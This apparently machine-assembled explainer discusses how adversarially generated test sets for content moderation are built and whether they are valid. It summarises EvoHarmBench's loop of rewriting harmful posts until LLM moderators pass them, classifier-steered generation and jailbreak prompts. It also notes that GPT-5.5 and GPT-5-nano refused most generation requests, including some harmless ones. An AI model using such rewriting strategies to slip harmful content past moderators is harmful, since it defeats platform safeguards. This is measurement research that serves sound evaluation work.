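# Adversarially generated test sets for content moderation and their validity

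## What does it mean to test a moderation system with inputs it helped to produce?

Content moderation is the practice of deciding which posts, messages or images on an online service break its written rules, and acting on those that do. People cannot read everything that users submit, so large services leave the first decision to a moderation system, which may be a classifier (a program trained to sort inputs into categories), a language model, or several checks in layers. Operators test such a system on inputs whose correct verdict they already know. An adversarially generated test set consists of inputs written or chosen to make the system fail. The system under test sometimes helps to produce these inputs, either by writing them itself or by returning verdicts that guide another writer toward its weak points over several rounds. Each round consists of writing inputs, running the system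 on them and using the results to write the next batch.

### From policy to verdict

Moderation starts from a written policy. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023) describes five main categories in the policy for OpenAI's classifier: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some categories are graded by severity. A threat against an ethnic group is ranked as more severe than a derogatory stereotype, and a neutral mention of the group does not violate the policy. The classifier gives content a score for each category, and the content counts as violating if a score is above a threshold that someone has set.

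Acting on the verdict is a separate step. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes one model that predicts, for example, whether a post is hate speech, and a different system that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide leaves this step to the developers who use its scores. The same kind of system can check a social network post, a prompt to a chatbot or the chatbot's reply.

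A moderation system can make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is violating content that it lets through. A false alarm, or false positive, is permitted content that it flags. Changing how confident the system must be before it flags content reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's announcement in January 2025 that Meta's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content". The expected effect was fewer false alarms and more misses, even with the same model.

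Two ratios summarise these errors. Recall is the share of violating content that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged content that violates the policy. The counts below are invented, for a single system that flags 90% of violating items and 1% of permitted ones. The only real figure is 0.04%, the share of sampled user prompts in which Markov and colleagues found self-harm content.

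| | Test set: 10,000 items, 10% violating | Live traffic: 1,000,000 items, 0.04% violating |
|---|---|---|
| Violating, flagged | 900 | 360 |
| Violating, let through (misses) | 100 | 40 |
| Permitted, flagged (false alarms) | 90 | 9,996 |
| Permitted, let through | 8,910 | 989,604 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 91% | 3.5% |

Live traffic means the content that real users submit, in its natural proportions. Recall is the same in both columns, but precision is much lower on live traffic, because harmless prompts are so common there that the 1% flagged by mistake outnumber the 90% of harmful prompts that the system catches. If *p* is the share of violating content, *r* the recall and *f* the share of permitted content that the system flags, precision equals *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). As *p* shrinks, the second term in the denominator dominates and precision falls.

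Accuracy alone does not show any of this. In the right-hand column, a system that flagged nothing would be correct 99.96% of the time, while the system in the table is correct 99.0% of the time. OpenAI's team had the same problem when it audited its human labellers. Agreement on randomly chosen items could look excellent simply because nearly all of them were harmless, so the team drew its audit samples from items that the labellers or the model had marked as violating.

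### Why fixed test sets wear out

Because harmful content is rare, randomly sampling live traffic is also an inefficient way to find what a moderation system misses. Hateful content involving threats made up 0.017% of the prompts OpenAI sampled, so 10,000 random prompts would contain about two examples. Fixed collections of labelled examples avoid this shortage, but they do not stay useful for long.

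One reason is that models come to score near the top of existing tests. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models approach the highest observed score and their scores are statistically indistinguishable. Their index compares the gap between the first-ranked and fifth-ranked models with the uncertainty in that gap, and a benchmark counts as highly saturated when the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. By this measure, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks qualified. The exact count depends on how the index is calculated. When the researchers changed how test size enters the uncertainty, the ranking of benchmarks barely moved, but fewer than a quarter of them stayed in the same saturation band. The sample also covers language-model tests in general, including coding and reasoning, although AI companies have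 also seen scores near the maximum on their own safety test sets. Akhtar and colleagues suggest several remedies, including larger tests, regular refreshes and adversarially collected data. Their statistics best support larger tests, while the case for adversarial data rests on a few benchmarks that have stayed useful.

Users change how they write. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* mentions evolving slang and coded language for drug sales. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) introduces its experiment with "gammon", a cut of ham whose name became an insult in British political argument. The experiment ranked 20 language models and classifiers, none newer than the GPT-4o generation, on four fixed hate-speech tests, then on Reddit posts grouped by year from 2017 to 2022, and then on sentence pairs in which a newly coined word replaced an older one.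 Rank on the fixed tests did not demonstrably predict rank on the other two. Most of the correlations were slightly negative, but every confidence interval included zero, so the results do not establish an inverse relationship either.

Some users change their wording because the system has just blocked them. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, argue that a fixed test can show whether a moderator recognises past evasions, but not how it handles someone who revises a blocked post and tries again.

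Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* distinguishes standard test sets, which mirror the content a product will encounter, from adversarial ones, which contain inputs likely to cause a failure. Google includes innocuous-seeming questions on sensitive subjects among these inputs. Adversarial testing can reveal errors that nobody thought to look for. Before a release, OpenAI's staff tried by hand to make their own classifier fail and found that it gave high hate scores to text containing a hash sign, probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets.

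### Build it, break it, fix it

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, repeated this kind of attack in rounds, an idea they borrowed from work on writing secure software. They trained a classifier on Wikipedia discussion comments that human labellers had marked as toxic or not, then asked crowdworkers to submit messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. They retrained the classifier on these messages and had the workers try again. Each of the three rounds yielded 1,000 messages. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

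Workers could score up to five points, with two tries at each. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third, so the retrained classifiers had become much harder to fool. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the offensive messages that workers wrote with no classifier to beat, compared with 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. Workers turned instead to figurative language, negation and insults that depend on knowledge of the world.

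In the same experiment, recall on the original Wikipedia comments rose from 81.5% to 86.1% between the first classifier and the last, while precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. Some of the new robustness therefore seems to come from flagging more readily. The original classifier caught none of the adversarial messages in any round, because a message entered the set only if that classifier had missed it. The same classifier caught about four out of five offensive Wikipedia comments.

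### Who writes the test

In that experiment, people wrote the inputs and also acted as the judge, meaning whoever decides the correct verdict on an input. Language models can now do either job. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of these models at every stage of moderation, from producing training examples to stress-testing the finished system. A system can therefore contribute to its own test in three ways.

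In a self-written test, the moderation system writes the inputs itself. Self-play training works in a similar way. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a single model takes turns as attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request into a stealthier one, or a harmless request into one that only looks suspicious, and the defender responds to the result. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. The defender writes a reply, but if it gave a verdict of "allowed" or "not allowed" instead, the game would be a self-written moderation test.

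A model can write violating test cases for itself only if its safety training doesn't prevent it from producing such content. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study by prompting nine models about 34 identity groups, with and without two older jailbreak prompts (wordings meant to get around a model's safety training). GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS each returned 1,836 outputs, none of them hateful, while a small model from Mistral produced 1,253 hateful ones. A language model labelled the outputs, but it agreed with human labels on all 200 that the researchers checked from the two newer OpenAI models, so the zeros for those two are probably correct. The zeros show only that a known set of prompts had stopped producing hateful text from these models, and other prompts might still produce it. Still, a test that such a cautious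 model writes for itself might contain no violating content, in which case it could reveal false alarms but not misses.

A test can also be system-steered, meaning that the system's verdicts guide a different writer. Jian and colleagues start from real posts on Chinese platforms and have one language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, rewrite them. The moderator under test then judges each rewrite. The writing side analyzes which ones passed and proposes a new approach, and the procedure keeps it only if it scores higher than the last. The moderator's errors therefore determine what the final set looks like, even though it writes none of the posts. The researchers chose DeepSeek partly because it was less cautious than the leading models being tested, which avoids the empty test.

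In the last arrangement, a product both generates content and moderates it. OpenAI lets developers request a model's reply together with moderation scores for the prompt and the reply. The model generates as usual, and the developer can check the scores before a user sees anything. To test this setup, a tester might send prompts designed to draw out prohibited text and use the replies as test inputs for the moderation layer. A low count of misses could mean that the moderation layer is good or that the model seldom produced prohibited text, so the tester needs to count all the violating replies as well as the ones the moderation layer missed.

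### What a failure rate is evidence of

All three arrangements produce a score, usually an attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial inputs that get past the system while still breaking the policy. The score's validity determines what anyone can conclude from it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which reviewed 445 research articles on language-model benchmarks and found weaknesses in almost every one, describes validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for a claim about the thing of interest. For a moderation system, the thing of interest is failure in live traffic.

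Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate, much as a survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for a wider group of patients. An estimate needs a defined target, so researchers have to specify which attacks the rate covers, under what conditions attackers work, and what counts as success. Otherwise two rates may not be comparable, just as two-year survival on a new drug is not comparable with three-year survival on an old one. The problem is especially serious for tests that run in rounds, because every round replaces the inputs. If the rate were 30% in the first round and 60% in the fifth, for example, the two figures would describe different populations of text.

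After twelve rounds of rewriting by a language model, the posts in *EvoHarmBench* got past seven leading language models 80.3% of the time on average, with their harmful meaning still recognisable. This is a serious result, but it does not mean that these models would miss four in five violating posts on a live platform. Every starting post had already escaped a platform's moderation before users reported it, and the rewriting then made it harder to detect. Jian and colleagues reply in effect that real users do revise blocked posts, and their starting material did come from real users. How many users would revise a post that many times, or arrive at similar wording, is a separate empirical question.

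Some evidence suggests that adversarial rounds can become less like ordinary writing. The models tested in *Hatevolution* included four versions of one classifier, trained on successive rounds of hate speech that people had written to fool it. On the dated Reddit posts, the first-round version scored 0.598 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The versions with more adversarial training scored 0.553, 0.564 and 0.592. The gaps are small and the data come from a single source, but one would expect the scores to rise if the later rounds had captured more of what people write on Reddit.

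When the attack success rate against an unchanged system rises from round to round, there are two possible explanations, which can't be distinguished by the rate alone. The rounds may have exposed a real weakness that users will find or have already found. Or the inputs may have drifted toward text that no user would submit, in which case the rise reflects the generator's skill more than any danger to the platform.

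## How are the test inputs generated, and how is each round made harder?

How a test produces its rounds partly determines which of these explanations is more plausible. If the procedure keeps any text that gets past the system, later rounds can fill up with text that no longer breaks the policy. If it also checks that the meaning is still harmful, the generator has to find ways to express that meaning that are harder to detect.

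### The general loop

Most system-steered tests follow some version of this loop:

1. The tester chooses seeds, meaning starting examples whose correct verdict the tester already knows.
2. The generator writes one or more variants of each seed.
3. The system under test gives a verdict on each variant.
4. A judge checks whether the variant still deserves the seed's verdict. A variant of a violating post has to break the policy too.
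5. The tester keeps the variants that fooled the system and passed the judge's check, and discards the rest.
6. A person or a model works out why the discarded variants failed.
7. The generator receives revised instructions based on that diagnosis, and the next round begins.
8. The tester stops after a set number of rounds, or when the results stop improving.

The diagnosis and the revised instructions make each round harder than the one before. Without them, the generator would only make more attempts at the same task, and any additional misses would come from the number of attempts. Leaving out the judge saves money, but it can reward the generator for harmless text that the moderation system correctly allows.

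### EvoHarmBench, step by step

Jian and colleagues included all of these steps. Their seeds are 5,002 posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. A language model first picked out posts whose writers seemed to have disguised their meaning. Two moderation experts then independently labelled each post with its category, plain meaning and kind of disguise, and a third checked the labels. There are five categories of about 1,000 posts each: advertising that draws users off the platform, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. The equal shares make the categories easy to compare, but they are not an estimate of each category's share of live traffic.

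Software sorted the posts by similarity of meaning into 47 groups, then divided these into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts. The cap of 25 stops a few common patterns from dominating the results. The loop develops one strategy, a set of written instructions, for each cluster rather than searching for the best rewrite of each post, so a strategy scores well only if it works on many similar posts.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp fills all three roles in the loop besides the moderation system. The rewriting model applies the current strategy to every post in the cluster. The moderation system then passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a short reason. The comparison model compares each rewrite with the original and rates from 1 to 5 how well a reader could still recover the harmful meaning. The reflection model receives the verdicts, reasons, ratings and earlier strategies, and proposes a new strategy based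 on a diagnosis of what went wrong: the moderation system still recognises the posts, the rewrites have become too obscure for people, or successive strategies keep alternating between these two failures.

A new strategy replaces the old one in the next round only if it scores higher on the same posts. The loop ends after 12 rounds. Each round rewrites the original posts, not the previous round's output, so small distortions don't accumulate. However, the reported results come from the same posts used to choose the strategy, so they don't show how well it would work on new posts of the same kind.

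### Scoring a strategy

The score that decides whether a strategy survives combines evasion with preserved meaning. For each post, *b* is 1 if the rewrite gets past the moderator and 0 if it does not. The comparison model's rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gives *c* = (rating − 1) / 4. For a cluster of *n* posts:

Score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*b* × *c*)

The formula multiplies the two values, so a rewrite scores zero if the moderator blocks it or if its harmful meaning has disappeared. For the main results, Jian and colleagues instead use an attack success rate. A rewrite counts as a success if *b* = 1 and *c* is at least 0.5 (a rating of 3 or more). The four rewrites below are invented.

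| Rewrite | Moderator's verdict | *b* | Rating | *c* | *b* × *c* | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passed | 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| B | Passed | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| C | Passed | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No |
| D | Blocked | 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | No |

The score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.44, and the attack success rate is 2/4 = 50%. One can change without the other. If a revised strategy raised the rating of rewrite B from 3 to 4 and changed nothing else, the score would rise to 0.50 and the procedure would keep the revision, but the success rate would still be 50%.

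### What twelve rounds did

To see how much the loop added, Jian and colleagues also had the same seven leading models judge the original, unrewritten posts.

| Moderation system | Original posts missed | Attack success after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
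| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The rate roughly doubled for every model. The moderators used the same prompts both times and were instructed to let a post through when the evidence was insufficient. That instruction may have raised both rates, but it cannot explain the gap between them. However, the gap includes the effect of the first rewrite, which the generator wrote before it had any feedback. Comparing a single rewrite with twelve rounds would better show how much the feedback contributed.

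The researchers plot success by round, starting from that first attempt. Success rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, which they take as a sign that a few rounds are enough to find effective patterns. Because the procedure discards every strategy that fails to improve the score, the curves can hardly fall. The plateau means that this generator had mostly stopped finding better strategies, though a different one might have kept improving.

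Abusive posts were the hardest to get past the leading models, with an average success rate of 62.5%, compared with 91.7% for pornographic posts. Jian and colleagues also tested three small open models, each with and without extra training on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform. These six versions did worse overall, with an average success rate of 91.2% against them. The extra training had no consistent effect. The success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% against one model but rose from 90.6% to 92.5% against another.

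All of the seeds are violating posts, so the test does not measure false alarms, and a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

### How much depends on the generator and the judge

Jian and colleagues also tested replacing DeepSeek in the other three roles while keeping Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator. The attack success rate fell from 73.0% with DeepSeek to 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5. An attack success rate is therefore specific to a particular pairing of attacker and moderator.

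Refusals account for most of the drop with GPT-5.5. For 79.5% of requests, it refused, returned a warning or wrote text that complied with the policy. About 60% of the remaining requests succeeded, which is much closer to DeepSeek's rate. These may have been the easier requests, so the 60% only roughly indicates GPT-5.5's skill. The swap also replaced the judge, so stricter judging of the rewrites could explain some of the difference between the three models.

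The researchers also tested transfer by taking 1,000 final rewrites tuned against each of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and giving them to the other two models. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded, or about 66% to 73% of the success rate against the original target. These ratios overstate transfer, because the three models missed 32% to 37% of the posts even without rewriting. Transferred rewrites raised that miss rate by 14 to 21 percentage points, while rewrites tuned to the model itself raised it by 36 to 41. Roughly two-fifths to a half of the gain therefore seems to come from weaknesses that the models share.

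All of these success rates rely on the comparison model's ratings, which do little to separate rewrites that kept their meaning from those that lost it. Two annotators and a supervisor checked 438 rewrites that had got past a moderator. They judged 228 of the 272 that the comparison model had counted as successes to be still harmful, along with 128 of the 166 (77%) that it had rejected as too obscure. The model's precision was therefore 83.8%, only slightly above the 81.3% of all checked rewrites that people judged harmful.

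The true success rate may be lower than the 80.3% average that Jian and colleagues report for the seven leading models. They treat their success rate as a conservative lower bound because the comparison model rejects many rewrites that people still understand. But if only 83.8% of the counted successes for these models are genuine, the average falls to about 67%. Wrongly rejected rewrites could add at most 15 points, and only if all the remaining rewrites had got past the moderator. That would put the true rate between about 67% and 82%. Even 67% would be far above the 38.4% for the original posts, so the main finding stands.

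### Other ways to steer the generator

The moderator in this loop gives feedback on finished texts. An older method used a classifier's feedback on every word. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half toxic and half benign. For 14,174 of these, a hate-speech classifier called HateBERT helped to choose the words. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability, and the method ranked the candidates by a weighted sum:

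λ₁ × log *p*(next word, given the text so far) + λ₂ × log *q*(text including that word)

Here *p* is the language model's probability, which kept the sentences fluent, and *q* is the classifier's probability that the text belongs to the wrong class. The researchers set both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to 0.5. To produce likely misses, they gave GPT-3 toxic examples to imitate and favoured words that raised the classifier's probability that the text was benign. They did the reverse to produce likely false alarms, giving GPT-3 benign examples and favouring words that raised the probability that the text was toxic.

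In a comparison on 125 prompts, 26.4% of the steered statements fooled the classifier, against 16.8% of those GPT-3 wrote without steering. But human raters found only 40.3% of the steered statements from toxic prompts to be toxic, down from 67.7% without steering, so many of the intended misses had the wrong label. Steering can easily make a toxic statement look benign to the classifier by actually making it benign, and nothing in the formula prevents this. Despite its weaknesses, the comparison rating in *EvoHarmBench* addresses this problem.

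Like *ToxiGen*, *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) covers both misses and false alarms. It describes a pipeline for moderating misleading web pages. The pipeline's generator works from real content and writes misleading cases that look honest and honest cases that look misleading. Its instructions are to use only scenarios plausible for the particular brand and page, and to prefer quality over quantity.

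A generator can also use the target's earlier mistakes to write entirely new questions. *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina et al., 2025) describes such a method for language models in general. The target first answers an existing test. The generator takes a sample of the target's right and wrong answers, usually with its written reasoning, and produces a hypothesis about what the target is bad at. It then writes a question to test that hypothesis. A separate model checks whether the question is valid and difficult, and software rejects it if it is too similar to earlier ones. The generator uses feedback from these checks in its next attempt.

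The judge removed 40% to 70% of the proposed questions and the similarity check removed another 20% to 50%, so more than half were left out of the final test. In a small human check, 20 people reviewed 20 questions from one dataset, and the majority agreed with the judge on all of them.

In moderation, the generator might detect that a system fails to distinguish quoting a slur from using one, and write new posts that target this weakness. These posts could include kinds of content that no seed contains, whereas Jian and colleagues can only test variations on their 5,002 posts. But judging becomes harder, because the judge has no original post for comparison and must apply the policy to each new post from scratch.

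In the designs so far, the system under test stays the same while the inputs change. O'Neill, Miller and colleagues (2023) let both sides improve in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 write problematic prompts that looked acceptable, and a much weaker model, ada, classify them. They call ada the "judge", but it does the work of a moderation system, and a person decided the correct labels. They ran five rounds of 50 prompts. After each round, they trained ada on the labelled prompts. They did not train GPT-3.5, but added more examples of prompts that had fooled ada to its instructions.

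On a fixed set of held-out prompts, ada's accuracy rose from 80% to 98%, compared with 85% for GPT-4 at the time. The improvement was narrow, since the same classifier reached only 59% on a public collection of toxic comments until it was trained further on similar comments.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trained both the generator and the classifier. The generator earns a higher reward when the classifier gives less probability to the correct label, and the classifier then trains on the examples that it got wrong. In mathematical form, the classifier tries to minimise the following quantity while the generator tries to maximise it:

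Average of [−log *p*(correct label, given the generated text)] − β × D

The term D measures how far the generator has moved from its original way of writing, and β sets the penalty for moving. The penalty discourages the generator from winning with bizarre text. Deng and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, repeated updates lead to an equilibrium in which neither side can do better by changing alone. The proof assumes that rewriting a seed never changes its correct label, since each generated text keeps the seed's label. In practice, the researchers also filter the generated texts.

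Adversarial loops that update the classifier after each round are better suited to training than to measurement, because a lower failure rate might mean that the classifier has improved or that the generator is failing to find its remaining errors.

### When the system writes its own test

A moderator can write its own test only if it is a language model, since a classifier such as HateBERT can score text but can't write it. Jian and colleagues never tested a moderator on inputs it wrote itself, so their results don't show whether this biases the score. Other experiments give some idea of the practical effects.

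A company that tests its own model can see the model's probabilities and reasoning, while an outside tester may see only the verdict. Hartvigsen and colleagues had to limit their method to the 100 most likely next words at each step because OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 did not give them the full list.

The tester also doesn't need a second model to write the inputs, but the saving may be modest because most of the cost comes from the number of calls. If every round rewrites every post, as the algorithm in *EvoHarmBench* specifies, 12 rounds produce about 60,000 rewrites for each moderator. Each rewrite also needs a verdict and a comparison. Brown and colleagues used about a million input tokens (fragments of words) for every 40 questions. Someone still has to check the results of a self-written test, and the generator may not be able to do this itself. When Brown and colleagues asked their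 generator to assess the difficulty and correctness of its own questions, they noticed no improvement.

A self-written test can only be as hard as the system is able to make it. In one experiment, Brown and colleagues measured how badly models' forecasts violated the rules of probability, with higher scores meaning less consistent forecasts. Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, scored 0.37 on questions it generated itself and 0.71 on questions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o showed a similar gap, scoring 0.33 on Llama's questions and 0.62 on DeepSeek's, so Llama's questions were easier for both models. In the same way, a weak moderation system might pass its own test because it can't generate a hard one.

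Such a test can contain too little violating text if the model generating it refuses to write enough. GPT-5.5 has this difficulty, and *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports that the older GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 were also reluctant or failed to write openly toxic training examples, even with prompts designed to elicit them.

Refusals can remove harmless test items as well. In the study by Becker and colleagues, half of the 1,836 requests to each model asked for positive or neutral statements about a group. GPT-5-nano declined 1,521 requests, so it must have declined at least 603 of the 918 harmless ones. Two-thirds of the harmless requests were inside a jailbreak prompt, which probably explains most of these refusals. A self-written test that uses unusual instructions to obtain violating text could lose some of the harmless items it needs to measure false alarms.

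The missing items are unlikely to be a random sample. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked nine models to rewrite hateful text to remove the hatred. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and dataset. Refusals were most common on the dataset with the most references to identity groups, and the researchers think these references caused many of them. Disguising hatred is a different task, but if the same pattern holds, a self-written test would contain too few attacks on the groups that hate-speech rules are meant to protect.

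Generators also tend to repeat themselves. O'Neill and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to vary its topics and style, yet its prompts covered a limited range, perhaps because it kept returning to what had already worked. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* reports a similar problem with an attacker trained against a fixed defender: its attacks settled into a few themes. When one model played both roles and kept learning in both, the attacks were 17.8% more diverse. The variety probably came from the defender changing along with the attacker, rather than from the model writing its own tests. A system under test normally stays fixed so that its results can be compared between rounds, which is closer to the setup that produced repetitive attacks. A similarity check like the one Brown and colleagues used can reject near-duplicates, so that many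 versions of a single weakness are not counted as separate failures.

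## How is difficulty measured, and did it rise from round to round?

A rising attack success rate shows only that one system fails more often. Other systems, human reviewers and the generator might rank the difficulty of the same inputs differently.

### Four meanings of "harder"

An input is hard for the system under test if that system often gives the wrong verdict on it. It is hard for a panel of other systems if many of them get it wrong too. It is hard for people if reviewers disagree about the verdict or take a long time to reach one. A generator can also label an input hard, often because it was instructed to produce a hard one.

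These measures can conflict for a single item. Suppose a post advertises a prohibited product under a nickname known mainly on one forum. The system under test allows the post in nine out of ten wordings. Eight of ten other moderation systems flag it because their training data includes the nickname. Two of five human reviewers know the forum and flag the post at once, while the other three allow it or spend several minutes looking up the term. The generator rates the post 2 out of 5 for difficulty because it is one plain sentence. The post is therefore hard for the system under test and most of the reviewers, but easy for the other systems and by the generator's rating.

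The right measure depends on what the tester wants to know. An operator repairing one system needs to find what that system misses, even if every competitor catches it. Anyone comparing products needs a panel of systems, because selecting inputs against one system puts it at a disadvantage, as happened to Dinan and colleagues' original classifier. Disagreement among reviewers may mean that the content is subtle, but it may also mean that the policy is unclear or that the verdict treated as correct is wrong.

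Jian and colleagues mainly measured how difficult the rewrites were for the system under test, so the plateau in their success rate applies only to that system. The rewrites might still have been getting harder or easier for other systems.

### What a generator's own rating is worth

Declared difficulty, the level a writer assigns to a question, is easy to collect. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had language models write test questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Most of the sets came from six models, and a panel of ten models answered them. The models that wrote the questions gave each one a level from L1, for simple recall, to L5, for very hard reasoning in several steps. The researchers list the correlation between declared and measured difficulty among their metrics but do not report its value, so their results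 don't establish whether L5 questions were harder for the panel than L1 questions.

They do report the share of questions that their quality checks removed at each level: 4.3% at L1, 6.2% at L2, 10.6% at L3, 16.0% at L4 and 19.9% at L5. The checks also removed 18.5% of the questions that the writers had designed as adversarial, compared with 8.1% of the standard ones. Asking a model for harder questions therefore produced a larger share of unusable ones.

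Some of this increase may have other causes. The checks removed 24% of questions that required a structured answer but only 6% of multiple-choice questions, so the pattern could partly reflect the formats that writers chose for hard questions. The quality judge also saw a sample of the panel's answers and may have marked some questions as flawed when they were only hard. Still, the remaining questions were not very hard for the panel. Depending on the writer, the models answered 81% to 86% of the automatically scored questions correctly, although the writers had rated about 30% of all questions L4 or L5.

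Zheng and colleagues suggest that many sets of questions are "hard for the wrong reason", such as ambiguity or an incorrect answer key. Writers who had more questions rejected also tended to write questions that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones (correlation −0.62). This is weak evidence because there were only six writers, but it fits the rejection rates.

Researchers have also compared models' ratings with difficulty measured on human exam-takers. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, gave ten models 1,031 questions from ENEM, a national exam in Brazil. The best models ranked the questions moderately well but systematically underestimated their difficulty. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), GPT-4.1 had the best agreement score on a reading and writing test, 0.578, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is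 chance. The newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models didn't necessarily match students' difficulties better, though they agreed more with one another. The researchers partly blame the models' poor awareness of their own limitations.

None of these studies tested moderation, but a moderator that rates the difficulty of its own test posts faces a similar problem, because it has to predict which ones it will misjudge. Its ratings can help sort posts for review, but only verdicts from real systems and people can show whether a round was harder than the one before.

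### Putting systems and items on one scale

A failure rate combines the difficulty of the items with the ability of the system. Item response theory, which exam designers developed to separate the two, gives each system an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b*. In the one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, only the gap between them matters:

P(correct verdict) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*)))

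When ability equals difficulty, the system has a 50% chance of a correct verdict. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct verdict by about 2.7. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems, treats attacks the same way. A strong attack is a difficult item, and a correct response means resisting the attack. The abilities and difficulties below are invented.

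| | Round 1 item (*b* = 0) | Round 3 item (*b* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| System A (θ = 1) | 73% | 27% |
| System B (θ = 2) | 88% | 50% |
| System A after retraining (θ = 3) | 95% | 73% |

Suppose a tester runs System A on the round 1 item, retrains the system, and then runs it on the round 3 item. The second item is two units harder, but the system is now two units better, so the chance of a correct verdict is 73% both times and doesn't show either change.

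A tester can't separate a system's ability from the items' difficulty using one system's results from one round. If a system misses 80% of equally difficult items, the Rasch model gives only the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (*b*), θ − *b* = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.4. That result fits a weak system facing moderate items as well as a strong system facing very hard ones. To distinguish them, the tester needs to run old systems on new items or new systems on old items.

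The one-parameter model also assumes that every item separates strong systems from weak ones equally sharply. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) rejects this assumption for safety tests because their items vary substantially in this respect. It multiplies the gap θ − *b* by a second item parameter, *a*, called discrimination. When *a* is high, a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the result.

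Adding discrimination does not solve the problem of a new kind of evasion. Both versions give each system a single ability, so if System B is better than System A on familiar posts, they imply that it is also better on the new ones, however hard the new evasion is. In practice, System A could do better on the new posts if its training data happened to include the evasion and System B's did not. The tester then needs a separate ability for the new evasion, and cannot estimate it from the old items alone.

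Large collections of results suggest that a single ability is often not enough to summarise how models perform. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 192 models on 5,255 items from eight safety tests covering compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, and truthfulness. A single safety ability could not summarise the results, and the analysis used three.

Moderation has a simpler version of this problem. A system that flags posts more readily misses fewer harmful ones but wrongly flags more harmless ones, so its measured "ability" depends on the mix of harmful and harmless posts in the test. A tester should at least measure misses and false alarms separately before calling one round harder than another.

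### Four rounds of hate speech

In an early project, *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) kept enough overlap between rounds to allow some of these comparisons. They collected 41,255 entries over four rounds, 54% of them hateful. They trained their first classifier, M1, on 11 published datasets. Twenty trained annotators then helped write hateful and harmless entries intended to make the current classifier err, and they could see its verdict as they worked. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on the accumulated data.

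The instructions changed as well. In the second round, annotators received a list of known weaknesses to exploit. In the third and fourth, they based their entries on hateful material they found online. From the second round on, half the entries were small edits that reversed the correct verdict, such as changing the target of an insult from a protected group to a local council. Annotators made these edits without seeing the classifier's verdict.

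In the table below, the success rate is the share of entries, excluding edits, that fooled the current classifier. An agreement score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is the level expected by chance. The last four columns give F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes. M2 had trained on round 1, M3 on rounds 1 and 2, and M4 on rounds 1 to 3.

| Round | Annotators' success | Agreement on labels | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
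|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | not given | 44.8 | 90.2 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
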